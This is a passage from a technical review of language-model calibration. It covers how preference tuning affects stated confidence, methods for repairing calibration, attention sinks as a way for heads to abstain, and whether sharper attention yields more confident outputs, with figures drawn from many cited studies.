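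The difference comes from accuracy, which rose from 54.8 to 73.9 percent on the same mathematics problems. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 98.5 percent before PPO and 99.6 percent after. This sum rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. PPO therefore seems to have raised the model's stated confidence slightly in all 12, but in nine of them accuracy rose by more. The model's stated confidence was far too high on several tests before any reinforcement learning, so human preferences cannot be the only cause of its overconfidence.

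In a model tuned with RLHF, stated confidence can still be better calibrated than answer probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) compared the two, estimating answer probability from ten sampled replies to each question. For GPT-4, the calibration error on trivia questions was 0.078 for answer probability and 0.024 for stated confidence. On science questions the errors were 0.219 and 0.201, and asking the model for four candidate answers with probabilities reduced the error of stated confidence to 0.056. Claude 1 was an exception on the science questions, with an error of 0.216 for answer probability and 0.265 for stated confidence. Both measures were poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's errors were 0.445 for answer probability and 0.350 for stated confidence.

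More recent figures for stated confidence are no better on hard questions. *BAS* (2026) reports that on SimpleQA, the ECE of models such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini was typically between 0.6 and 0.9. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if it answers at most a quarter of the questions correctly, so these figures partly reflect the difficulty of the test. Using a small set of questions with known answers to adjust the stated confidence reduced the ECE to a few hundredths. A model can achieve that on a test it mostly fails by giving nearly every answer low confidence.

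These are not the strongest current models. Comparing those before and after post-training would require their base models, which outsiders can usually get only for open models.

### Answers a model had available but did not give

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied how tuned models distribute probability when they are wrong. They asked Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters short factual questions and added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin a correct answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2. In instruction-tuned models, these failures made up 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size.

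The answer to one question was Saint Basil's Cathedral. About half of the probability was on the right answer, but it was divided among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The model always chose the most probable token, so it began with "Mos" (0.312).

In about 80 percent of commitment failures, the model began with a correct token and then went wrong, as when the answer was Adam Smith and it wrote "Adam Levine". These cases are weaker evidence that the model had the answer available, because a high probability for "Adam" may have had nothing to do with Adam Smith. Cases in which the first token was wrong are clearer evidence, but they made up only 2.9 to 10.2 percent of wrong answers.

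Within those clearer cases, Yeom and colleagues compared tuned and base models. In tuned models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. They conclude that instruction tuning, not size alone, makes models commit more strongly to one answer, which helps or hurts depending on whether the answer is right.

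The figures leave out the cases where the preferred token was right, so a higher probability on wrong tokens does not by itself show overconfidence. Format may also explain part of the difference, since the first token from base models given the same prompt was often a filler word rather than an answer.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If biased rewards cause overconfidence, better rewards should reduce it. Leng and colleagues tried two changes to PPO, neither of which needs an answer key. In PPO-M, they gave the reward model extra training to prefer high scores on good replies and low scores on bad ones. In PPO-C, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its output during tuning:

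$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply's reward is 1 above average, full confidence adds 1 and zero confidence subtracts 1. If it is 1 below average, full confidence subtracts 1 and zero confidence adds 1.

On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C, with accuracy between 76 and 77 percent in all three cases. This is good evidence that the reward affects stated confidence, because the architecture and starting weights were the same. But under both ordinary PPO and PPO-C, the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. PPO-C lowered stated confidence overall without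 making it a much better guide to which answers were wrong. On mathematics problems answered without written reasoning, accuracy was about 10 percent and the ECE was still 0.80.

PPO-C ties confidence to the reward model's score, which may be wrong. When a program can check answers, the reward can depend on whether they are correct instead. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let q be the stated confidence, and set the reward to $c-(q-c)^2$. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and that maximum is $p^2$. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. So reinforcement learning does not have to make stated confidence too high, but this reward still pushes the token probability of the chosen answer towards 100 percent, and a model tuned this way could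 state 60 percent confidence while giving the same answer in every sample.

### Repairing token probabilities after tuning

Other methods correct token probabilities after preference tuning. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF shifts calibration unevenly, so they train a small add-on to choose a temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10 to 50 percent over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's probabilities as the guide, without needing to know the correct answers. On medical exam questions, this lowered the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model tuned with supervised learning and DPO from 0.252 to 0.054. With a small base model from another developer as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Base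 models evidently still hold information that can help calibrate tuned models.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a single temperature carries over to new data. They fitted a temperature on general instruction data for each of four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, these temperatures improved calibration in two models and worsened it in the other two. Temperatures fitted on questions like those in the test worked well for all four models, with an ECE between 0.022 and 0.059. Kadavath and colleagues' repair used one temperature for three evaluations of related models, but the newer results suggest that a temperature won't always carry over this way.

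Their alternative, called CALM, trains the model again at two levels. The lower level adjusts the weights to minimize cross-entropy on the training answers. The upper level gives each token in the vocabulary a temperature and a constant to add to its logit, and chooses these values to make predictions on other data more spread out. Minimizing cross-entropy is meant to stop the upper level from flattening all the predictions.

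| Model | ECE as tuned | ECE with temperature from other data | ECE with CALM | Accuracy as tuned | Accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM lowered the ECE of all four models, but Mistral lost eight points of accuracy, and results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. ECE fell less when the models wrote free-form answers to trivia questions, from an average of 0.085 to 0.067. Mistral's ECE on those questions was 0.074 before any correction, compared with 0.335 on multiple choice. So a tuned model can be badly overconfident in one format and much less so in another.

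*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes further fine-tuning with a calibration term in the loss, and reports a clear improvement for the same Llama model. But when Jin and colleagues tested the method on questions that differed from the training questions, it lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.178 to 0.171 and tripled Vicuna's.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

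Tuning can make a well-calibrated softmax transformer overconfident. This is evidence against the claim that softmax attention alone is enough to produce overconfidence. Softmax attention could still make a model more susceptible to overconfidence, though. Because it is present both before and after tuning, comparing the two doesn't show whether it affects how overconfident the model becomes.

The output softmax makes sharpening easy, but any network that has one, with or without attention, can scale up its logits. The formula for the tuned distribution contains the starting probabilities, the reward and β, but no term for how the network computes its logits.

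Attention could still be responsible for part of the change. Yeom and colleagues found that just before answering, instruction-tuned models placed about nine percentage points more of their last-layer attention on the question than base models did. This might help sharpen the answer, or it might only reflect that tuned models answer immediately. Comparing a model's base and tuned versions cannot settle which, because tuning changes all the weights together.

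Testing the weaker claim requires two base models that differ only in their attention mechanism and go through the same post-training. If tuning widens the gap between confidence and accuracy by 15 points in the softmax model but only 5 points in the other, softmax attention made the model more susceptible, even if both models were perfectly calibrated before tuning. If the gap widens by 15 points in both, softmax attention made no difference. None of these post-training studies varied the attention mechanism while keeping the tuning the same.

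## Whether attention sinks let a head abstain

According to the argument from normalization, an attention head has to output something even when nothing in the text is relevant, because its weights sum to one. But in trained transformers, many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Such a head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so in effect it abstains. A sink could therefore be a symptom of forced certainty or a way for the trained network to avoid it. If sinks do let the network avoid it, softmax attention doesn't have to pass on weak evidence as if it were strong.

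### When sinks form

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) credits the discovery of attention sinks to Xiao and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that large language models give the first few tokens a lot of attention regardless of what those tokens mean. Xiao and colleagues also found that performance on long texts collapses when these tokens' stored keys and values are deleted.

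Gu and colleagues found sinks in both small and large models, even when the input was random tokens. Sinks form during pretraining, once a model has trained effectively on enough data. Weight decay strengthens them, and a small learning rate weakens them. Changing the training data or the loss function can move the sink to a different position.

In Llama-3 8B, the first token's key vector is shorter than average, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries and so gets high scores. The token's value vector is also much shorter than average. Gu and colleagues conclude that the sink works like a bias added to the scores, storing surplus attention without contributing content. No sinks formed when they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with unnormalized sigmoid attention, so normalization is at least part of the cause.

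### Why a head would attend to the first token

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages vectors from several positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions become hard to tell apart. A sink slows this down by drawing weight away from the other tokens.

They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. Part of this difference may be because the model normally has that token, so the input without it was unfamiliar. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they confirmed both. In Llama 3.1 405B, almost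 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

A sink can switch a head off, as it does for one head in Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which has the shortest value vector in the sentence, so the head adds little to the output. Guo and colleagues (2024) found a similar head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but puts its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text.

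These heads are off because the input is not the kind they process, which is different from having weak evidence about the answer. For example, the absence of an apostrophe has no bearing on whether Paris is the capital of France.

### A task that requires a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo proves that a softmax model needs a sink to perform a simple version of this switching. The input is a series of vectors $x_1,\dots,x_L$. The first marks the start and has no other content, and one of the others carries a trigger mark. The correct output at position i is

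$$y_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{i-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{i}x_k & \text{if position } i \text{ is the trigger}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So the model should average the tokens so far when it reaches the trigger and output nothing anywhere else.

The theorem covers a single layer of softmax attention. As the worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on position 1 must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that away from the trigger, a fixed share of the weight falls on ordinary tokens. The output there can be close to zero only if the value matrix turns those tokens into vectors close to zero. But the model uses the same matrix at the trigger, so two inputs that differ in one of these tokens would get almost the same output there, although their correct averages differ. Only the first token can have a value vector of zero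 without causing an error at the trigger, because it has no content to average.

In a model with several attention layers, at least one layer must put nearly all its weight on position 1 at some non-trigger position. The sink is necessary because of softmax's normalization, not its exponential function. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not normalize, so all its weights can be zero at once, and Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on position 1. The one-layer theorem also extends to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a position never raises the weight of another.

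The experiments used sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on position 1 at every position except the trigger. A ReLU model was about as accurate and put almost no weight on position 1. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink while others had strong ones, which is consistent with the weaker theorem for deep models.

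The theorem covers models made only of attention layers, and it requires an output of exactly zero. In a full transformer, a later feed-forward layer could cancel some unwanted output. But for this task, normalization causes the sink, and the sink is how a softmax head abstains. Ran-Milo warns that penalizing sinks while keeping softmax may impair the head's ability to abstain or cause a sink to form elsewhere.

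### Training also concentrates attention

Sinks can form even when the task doesn't require them. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a minimal attention head in which training adjusts the scores $s_j$ and the value vectors freely, with a yes-or-no answer and log loss. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight of position j, and let $u_j$ measure how far its value vector points towards the right answer. When training proceeds in very small steps, these change at the rates

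$$\dot u_j=\gamma\,c\,a_j,\qquad \dot s_j=\gamma\,a_j\Bigl(u_j-\sum_k a_k u_k\Bigr)$$

Here γ is the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer, and c is a positive constant. A position whose value vector is more useful than average gains score at the expense of the others. Its larger weight then makes its value vector improve faster. If the weights start equal, this feedback eventually puts all the weight on the position that began with the largest $u_j$, even though many solutions that spread the weight across positions would fit equally well.

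The process is slow because γ shrinks as the model improves. The cumulative push still grows without limit under log loss, roughly as the logarithm of training time, but it is finite under squared error, so concentration is only partial in that case. Varre and colleagues attribute the effect to training the scores and values together. It doesn't occur with unnormalized sigmoid or ReLU attention, where the average is not subtracted from each $u_j$. They also compared two published language models with 7 billion parameters, matched in settings and computing power, and found that heads in the softmax model put a much larger share of their weight on the top position than heads in the sigmoid model.

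Ran-Milo argues that sinks on the trigger task are not a by-product of optimization. This is compatible with the result from Varre and colleagues, because every accurate softmax model has a sink on the trigger task, while they study a case where a sink is optional and training produces one anyway. A sink in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that the head needed to abstain. However, the position that receives the most weight in Varre and colleagues' model has the most useful value vector, whereas the sinks that Gu and Barbero measured have unusually short ones. The training dynamics explain why weight concentrates on one position, but not why that position contributes so little.

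### Built-in ways to abstain

If sinks are a makeshift off switch, a model with a proper one should not need them. In a 2023 blog post, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax so that a head can output nothing. A more general version replaces the 1 with a learned term:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

This is equivalent to adding an imaginary position with score b and a value vector of zero. Setting b to 0 gives Miller's version. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models learn a separate b for each head. When the scores of all the real positions are far below b, their weights all approach zero.

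*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compared these designs in language models with 10 to 350 million parameters, trained on the same web text in the same order. At the smallest size, ordinary softmax had a loss of 4.212. The added 1 lowered it by 0.016 and the learned term by 0.019, while a learned extra token at the start of the text made no clear difference. At 124 million parameters, the learned term lowered the loss by only 0.005. At 350 million, the average reduction was 0.010, but most of it came from one of three training runs.

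The learned term replaced the first token as the sink. At 124 million parameters, the ordinary model put 6.0 percent of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was 42 percent of the typical length. With the learned term, the first token got 0.5 percent of the attention and its value vector had normal length. The imaginary position's share of attention grew from 12 percent in the smallest model to 54 percent in the largest.

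This is good evidence that ordinary sinks let heads abstain, because models stop forming them when heads have another way to abstain. The small differences in loss also suggest that ordinary sinks work nearly as well as the alternative, at least for predicting text. The same pattern appears in gpt-oss-20b, where the imaginary positions receive 48 percent of the attention in layers that attend only to nearby text and 34 percent in layers that attend to all of it. Six of the full-attention layers still put 9 to 17 percent on the first token, but that token's value vector in those layers is at least as long as usual, so the heads are probably using it as content.

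Abstaining also protects a model from irrelevant material. Wang added value vectors from unrelated text to the shortest quarter of the value vectors in each head. When the amount added was moderate, loss rose by 0.110 in the ordinary 124-million-parameter model but by only 0.021 in the model with the learned term. The second model put less attention on the corrupted positions because the imaginary position received 31 percent of the total.

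Gated attention multiplies a head's output, or its value vectors, by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1. Wang reports that Qiu and colleagues (2025) computed the gate from the current token and applied it to the output, which lowered pretraining loss and made sinks disappear. In Wang's experiments, the sink remained when the gate was computed from each value vector instead, because that gate doesn't depend on the current token's query.

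*Specialization of softmax attention heads* shows why the off switch must respond to the input. In its task, different heads suit different inputs. Multiplying each head's output by a learned constant cannot remove the noise from unsuitable heads, because the constant is the same for every input. Normalizing the weights across heads reduced error in that study and is the Bayes-optimal solution. The weights within each head then no longer have to sum to one, but the combined weights still do, which is appropriate because the informative token is always present.

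All of these studies measured prediction loss or error, and none measured calibration.

### How a sink can carry the strength of the evidence

A sink can do more than switch a head on and off. Suppose a head estimates the chance that a coin lands heads by attending equally to every past toss, with a value of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its output is 1.0 after 3 heads in 3 tosses and also after 300 heads in 300 tosses, so the number of tosses can't be recovered from the average.

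Now add one extra token with a value of 0.5 and twice the weight of a toss, which means its score is higher by log 2. After k heads in n tosses, the output is

$$\frac{k\cdot 1+2\cdot 0.5}{n+2}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the correct probability that the next toss is heads if every possible bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand.

| Tosses | Average without a sink | Weight on the sink | Output with a sink |
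|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 300 heads in 300 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| 2 heads in 3 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 200 heads in 300 | 0.667 | 0.007 | 0.666 |

The attention weights in each row sum to one. The sink acts as the prior, and its influence shrinks as evidence accumulates. Without the sink, the attention head would be overconfident by 20 percentage points after three coin flips in a row landed heads.

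A sink value of 0.5 is consistent with the finding that real sinks have value vectors near zero, because the number that represents an even chance depends on the coding. If heads is +1 and tails is −1, an even chance is 0. A sink with a value of zero and twice the weight of a toss then gives an output of 0.6 after three heads, which is 80 percent of the way from −1 to +1 and so represents an 80 percent chance of heads. With Miller's added 1 in place of the sink and toss scores of 0, the attention head would give 87.5 percent, which is correct for a different prior. Training could produce either result by raising or lowering the toss scores.

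The example generalizes. For any scores, a sink with score b and a value of zero changes the head's output to

$$o=\sigma\bigl(\text{LSE}(s)-b\bigr)\sum_j a_j v_j$$

where σ is the logistic function and $a_j$ are the ordinary softmax weights on the other positions. The sink thus brings back the log-sum-exp, which normalization discards, as the size of the head's output. It also gives the level of the scores a meaning, because their distance from b now affects the loss. The gate of Qiu and colleagues lacks this property, because it depends on the current token and not on how well the keys match.

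This shows only what softmax attention can represent, which may differ from what trained models do. Later layers would have to turn the size of the head's output into suitable logits. With the sink, copies also count as new evidence, so 300 reports of a single toss would raise the estimate to 0.997. Abstaining doesn't lower confidence by itself. If the rest of the network already gives an answer a probability of 94 percent, a head that adds nothing leaves it at 94 percent.

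### Sinks and hallucination

The closest evidence from trained language models is a correlation. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) measured how much attention each token receives on average from later tokens. It then trained a simple classifier to use the highest few values in every head to predict whether an answer was wrong. Across four open models and seven sets of questions, the classifier's AUC ranged from about 0.76 to 0.90, and it beat six other attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and question set.

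The classifier relied mostly on sinks with unusually long value vectors. Heads with these sinks are not abstaining, because a long value vector at a heavily weighted position dominates the head's output. This fits a distinction Wang cites from Fesser and colleagues (2026) between sinks that let a head do nothing and sinks that broadcast information to later positions. Only the broadcasting sinks would be a plausible source of confident errors. Binkowski and colleagues stress that their result is a correlation, and propose testing whether changing how sinks form reduces hallucination. They predicted errors rather than the gap between confidence and accuracy.

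Researchers have intervened on sinks in models that describe images. *SAGE* (2026) reports that false descriptions often follow soon after the model generates a sink token, and adjusts the model's output at those points. *KVSmooth* (2026) lists methods that reduce hallucination by moving attention away from sinks, but notes that such work has not explained why sinks would trigger hallucination. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes both attacks that cause hallucination by inducing extra sinks and methods that reduce it by preserving some existing ones. These mixed results make sense if sinks have more than one function.

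Removing a sink also doesn't guarantee that attention moves to the evidence. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), deleting the sinks among the image tokens left the output of most models almost unchanged. In four of them, the sink in the text gained 10 to 21 percentage points of the attention from the question, while the relevant part of the image gained none. Gemma-4's output did change, because its image sinks carried information. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that suppressing sinks in image generators changed how pictures looked but not how well they matched the prompt.

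### The missing test

No study appears to have added or removed sinks and measured the effect on calibration. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) uses "attention calibration" to mean adjusting attention weights to improve accuracy, not calibrating confidence. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) is closer, because it removes whole attention layers and measures ECE. But removing a layer also removes all the content its heads retrieve, so any change in calibration could have come from that.

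Part of the test requires no retraining, because anyone can change the sink terms in gpt-oss directly. Lowering b in every head makes the heads abstain less. An experimenter could then ask the model questions with zero, one or several independent passages supporting the answer, and compare token probability with accuracy at each level of support. If the sink terms carry information about the strength of the evidence, lowering them should raise confidence more than accuracy, especially where support is weakest. Any damage to a trained model may upset its calibration, so a control would disturb the attention scores in some other way that increases the loss by the same amount.

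The other part requires training matched base models with and without a learned sink term, as Wang did, and measuring the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Ordinary softmax models develop their own sinks, so this comparison might show little difference even if abstaining matters a lot. The experiment would also need a third model that makes abstaining difficult, for example by forbidding attention to the first token and penalizing any other position that attracts attention regardless of content. The experimenters would then have to check that no substitute sink had formed. If the third model were more overconfident than the other two at a similar loss, sinks would be reducing the overconfidence that normalization otherwise causes in ordinary transformers.

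## Whether sharper attention means more confident output

A head that puts all its weight on an attention sink has the sharpest attention possible, yet it adds almost nothing to the answer. Sharp attention therefore doesn't always mean confident output, although the two might still go together in most heads. Researchers have studied two opposite faults in attention, collapsing onto one position and spreading too thinly over a long text. Correcting either can make a model more accurate, but the model may still be overconfident or underconfident.

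### Two temperatures

A transformer has a temperature at each softmax. The attention temperature divides the attention scores, and the output temperature divides the logits. The $\sqrt{d_k}$ in the standard attention formula is an attention temperature that adjusts for the number of entries in a key but, as *TabICLv2* (2026) points out, not for the length of the text.

Nor does $\sqrt{d_k}$ fix how sharp attention is, because training can lengthen the query and key vectors. If every query doubles in length, every score doubles too, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, express this as a bound on each attention weight $a_j$:

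$$\frac{1}{L}\,e^{-2\Delta/T}\le a_j\le\frac{1}{L}\,e^{2\Delta/T}$$

Here L is the number of positions, T is the attention temperature, and Δ is the length of the query vector times the length of the longest key vector. If Δ/T is 0.1, every weight is within about 22 percent of an equal share, 1/L. If Δ/T is 2, a weight can be up to 55 times an equal share.

Changing the attention temperature before training may have little lasting effect, because training can undo the change by rescaling the matrices that produce queries and keys. The exception is a design that fixes the lengths of those vectors.

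### When attention collapses onto one position

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight:

$$H=-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$$

Attention entropy is zero when one position has all the weight and log n when n positions share it equally. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) found that very low attention entropy and unstable training occur together.

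*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) traces the collapse to softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the scores. By a standard approximation, if the scores for a large number $n$ of positions follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the entropy is about $\log n-\sigma^2/2$. Attention is then as spread out as equal weights on about 61 percent of the positions when the standard deviation is 1, and about 14 percent when it is 2.

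Hong and Lee also found that concentrated weights make the gradients explode. Attention methods that control the variance of the scores, or are insensitive to it, prevented the collapse in large language models and in a small transformer made only of attention layers.

A low temperature adds to the instability by making the weights respond more strongly to small changes in the scores. As its own score rises, a weight $a_j$ increases at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)/T$, which is at most 1/(4T). Mudarisov and colleagues give 1/(4T) as the limit for all the weights together, but the correct limit is 1/(2T), which is reached when two weights are each 1/2. In GPT-2, they found the sensitivity grew in proportion to 1/T at temperatures below 0.1 and was about a hundred times lower at 1 and above.

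Entropy collapse is thus mainly a training problem. A training run that diverges produces a poor model, not a competent but overconfident one.

### When attention spreads too thinly

Long texts cause the opposite problem. Suppose one position's score is 2 higher than all the others, which are equal. It gets a weight of 0.45 among 10 tokens but only 0.007 among 1,000. To keep a weight of 0.45 among 1,000 tokens, its lead would have to grow to 6.7.

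Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this dispersion is inevitable if the scores are bounded. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores and θ is the temperature, then every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta}\le a_j\le\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

With δ and θ fixed, all the weights approach zero as n grows. A transformer's scores are bounded because its finite vocabulary gives it a finite set of input vectors. Attention only averages vectors, and the feed-forward layers are continuous, so neither can make a bounded set unbounded. The weights of every head that attends to the whole text must therefore disperse eventually.

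The length at which this happens depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. A head with the average value could give any one position at most about 7 percent of its weight, while the head with the highest value could give one position more than 99 percent. Dispersion is therefore a serious limit for only some heads at practical lengths.

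Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6 percent on sets of 16 items, 53.8 percent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Mudarisov and colleagues show that the same limit holds if the exponential is replaced by any smooth, positive function that does not depend on the number of tokens, as long as the scores are bounded. They then examined GPT-2's attention on chapters of *War and Peace*. They selected the N tokens with the highest weights and added up their weighted vectors. Once N exceeded about 6 percent of the text (about 61 of 1,024 tokens), the distance between this sum and the remaining tokens was statistically indistinguishable from the distance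 for a random selection.

They also counted a selected token as distinguishable if its weighted vector was closer to the sum than any unselected token's was. As N grew, the share of selected tokens that were distinguishable levelled off at 70 to 85 percent. They suggest three heads could together cover 99 percent of the important tokens, but this assumes the heads miss tokens independently.

*Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry* shows that, under idealized conditions, the relative differences between weights do not vanish as attention disperses over longer inputs. In the example above, the leading position has 7.4 times the weight of any other position at both lengths. But the head's output is a weighted average, so 999 small weights together can still outweigh one larger one.

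### Remedies for dispersion

One remedy is to make the scores grow with the length of the text. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies them by s log n, where each head learns its own s. Suppose this makes the leading position's advantage over n − 1 equal competitors c log n. Its weight is then

$$\frac{n^c}{n^c+n-1}$$

As n grows, this weight approaches 0 if c is below 1 and approaches 1 if c is above 1. A lead of 2 among 10 tokens corresponds to a c of 0.87. With the same c, the lead among 1,000 tokens is 6 and the weight is 0.29, compared with 0.007 without the scaling.

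The right amount of scaling depends on the attention scores. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model in which the critical rate is log n, where n is the context length. With too little scaling, all the tokens' vectors end up pointing in the same direction, and with too much, each token attends only to itself. The paper uses this result to explain the logarithmic scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the critical rate depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one. Too little scaling fails to separate the highest-scoring tokens, and too much collapses the entropy.

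Sharper attention can help models find information in long texts. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) found that attention to the relevant text and accuracy both fell steeply as the context grew, and that extra training at test time improved both. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) found that scaling queries up more at later positions substantially reduced retrieval losses.

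A temperature can also respond to the attention pattern. Veličković and colleagues lowered it when attention entropy was high. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 items from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. The gain was small partly because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item, and sharpening the weights then makes the error worse. Gemma 2B fine-tuned with this adaptive temperature did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. *Learning to Focus* (2025) learns a temperature for each layer, but has to restrict its range because otherwise the temperature drifts and performance suffers.

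### Why attention does not determine confidence

These methods help a head find the right token, but the head's effect on confidence also depends on the value vectors it averages. Suppose a head spreads its weight equally over 1,000 tokens, and each token's value vector would raise the logit of answer A by 5 relative to B, the only alternative. Their average also raises it by 5, so a model that was undecided now gives A a probability of 99.3 percent, even though attention entropy is at its maximum. A head that puts all its weight on an attention sink with a value vector near zero has zero attention entropy but leaves the model near 50 percent.

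Sharpening attention can even lower confidence. Let $s_j$ be the score of position j, $u_j$ the amount by which its value vector raises the logit of A over B, and β the inverse of the attention temperature. The head's contribution to the difference between the two logits changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\sum_j a_j u_j=\sum_j a_j\,(s_j-\bar s)\,u_j=\text{Cov}_a(s,u)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score under the attention weights. Sharper attention therefore favours A only if the positions with higher scores tend to support A.

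Suppose three positions support A by 2, and a fourth supports B by 2 and has a score 1 higher than the others. If nothing else contributes, the results are as follows.

| Attention temperature | Weight on the fourth position | Attention entropy | Preferred answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (equal weights) | 0.25 | 1.39 | A | 73% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.27 | A | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.92 | B | 70% |
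| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | B | 86% |

As attention sharpens, confidence falls and then rises, and the most probable answer changes. Lowering the output temperature, by contrast, never changes which answer is most probable or reduces that answer's probability.

Dispersion can also cause confident errors. Veličković and colleagues consider an input with one item of type a and many of type b, where the correct answer is a. As the number of b items grows, the weight on a becomes too small for the computer to represent, and the network gives the same output as it would for an input containing only b. If it assigns b a probability of 99 percent on that input, it will do the same here, even though b is wrong.

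If the other tokens' value vectors point in different directions, they may instead cancel out. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) proves that if tokens are independent and their value vectors average zero, the variance of each entry in the head's output approaches zero as the text gets longer. With equal attention weights, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens shrinks the output to about a tenth of its size. The head then has almost no influence on the answer, so confidence depends on the rest of the network.

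### Attention entropy and output entropy in trained models

Output entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. If sharp attention generally made models confident, attention entropy and output entropy would rise and fall together. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, compared them for 97,995 tokens that Qwen3 models wrote while solving mathematics problems. The correlation was instead −0.19. More widely spread attention went with slightly more certain predictions, and a linear relationship would explain less than 4 percent of the variation.

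Peaks in output entropy did not generally coincide with peaks in attention entropy. Words such as "Maybe", "Wait" and "Then" often had concentrated attention but high output entropy, because the model could have continued in several ways. Words such as "divide" and "minus" were often predictable even though attention was spread over many positions. In one response, the model mistakenly wrote "x-2=e", and the wrong "e" had high output entropy.

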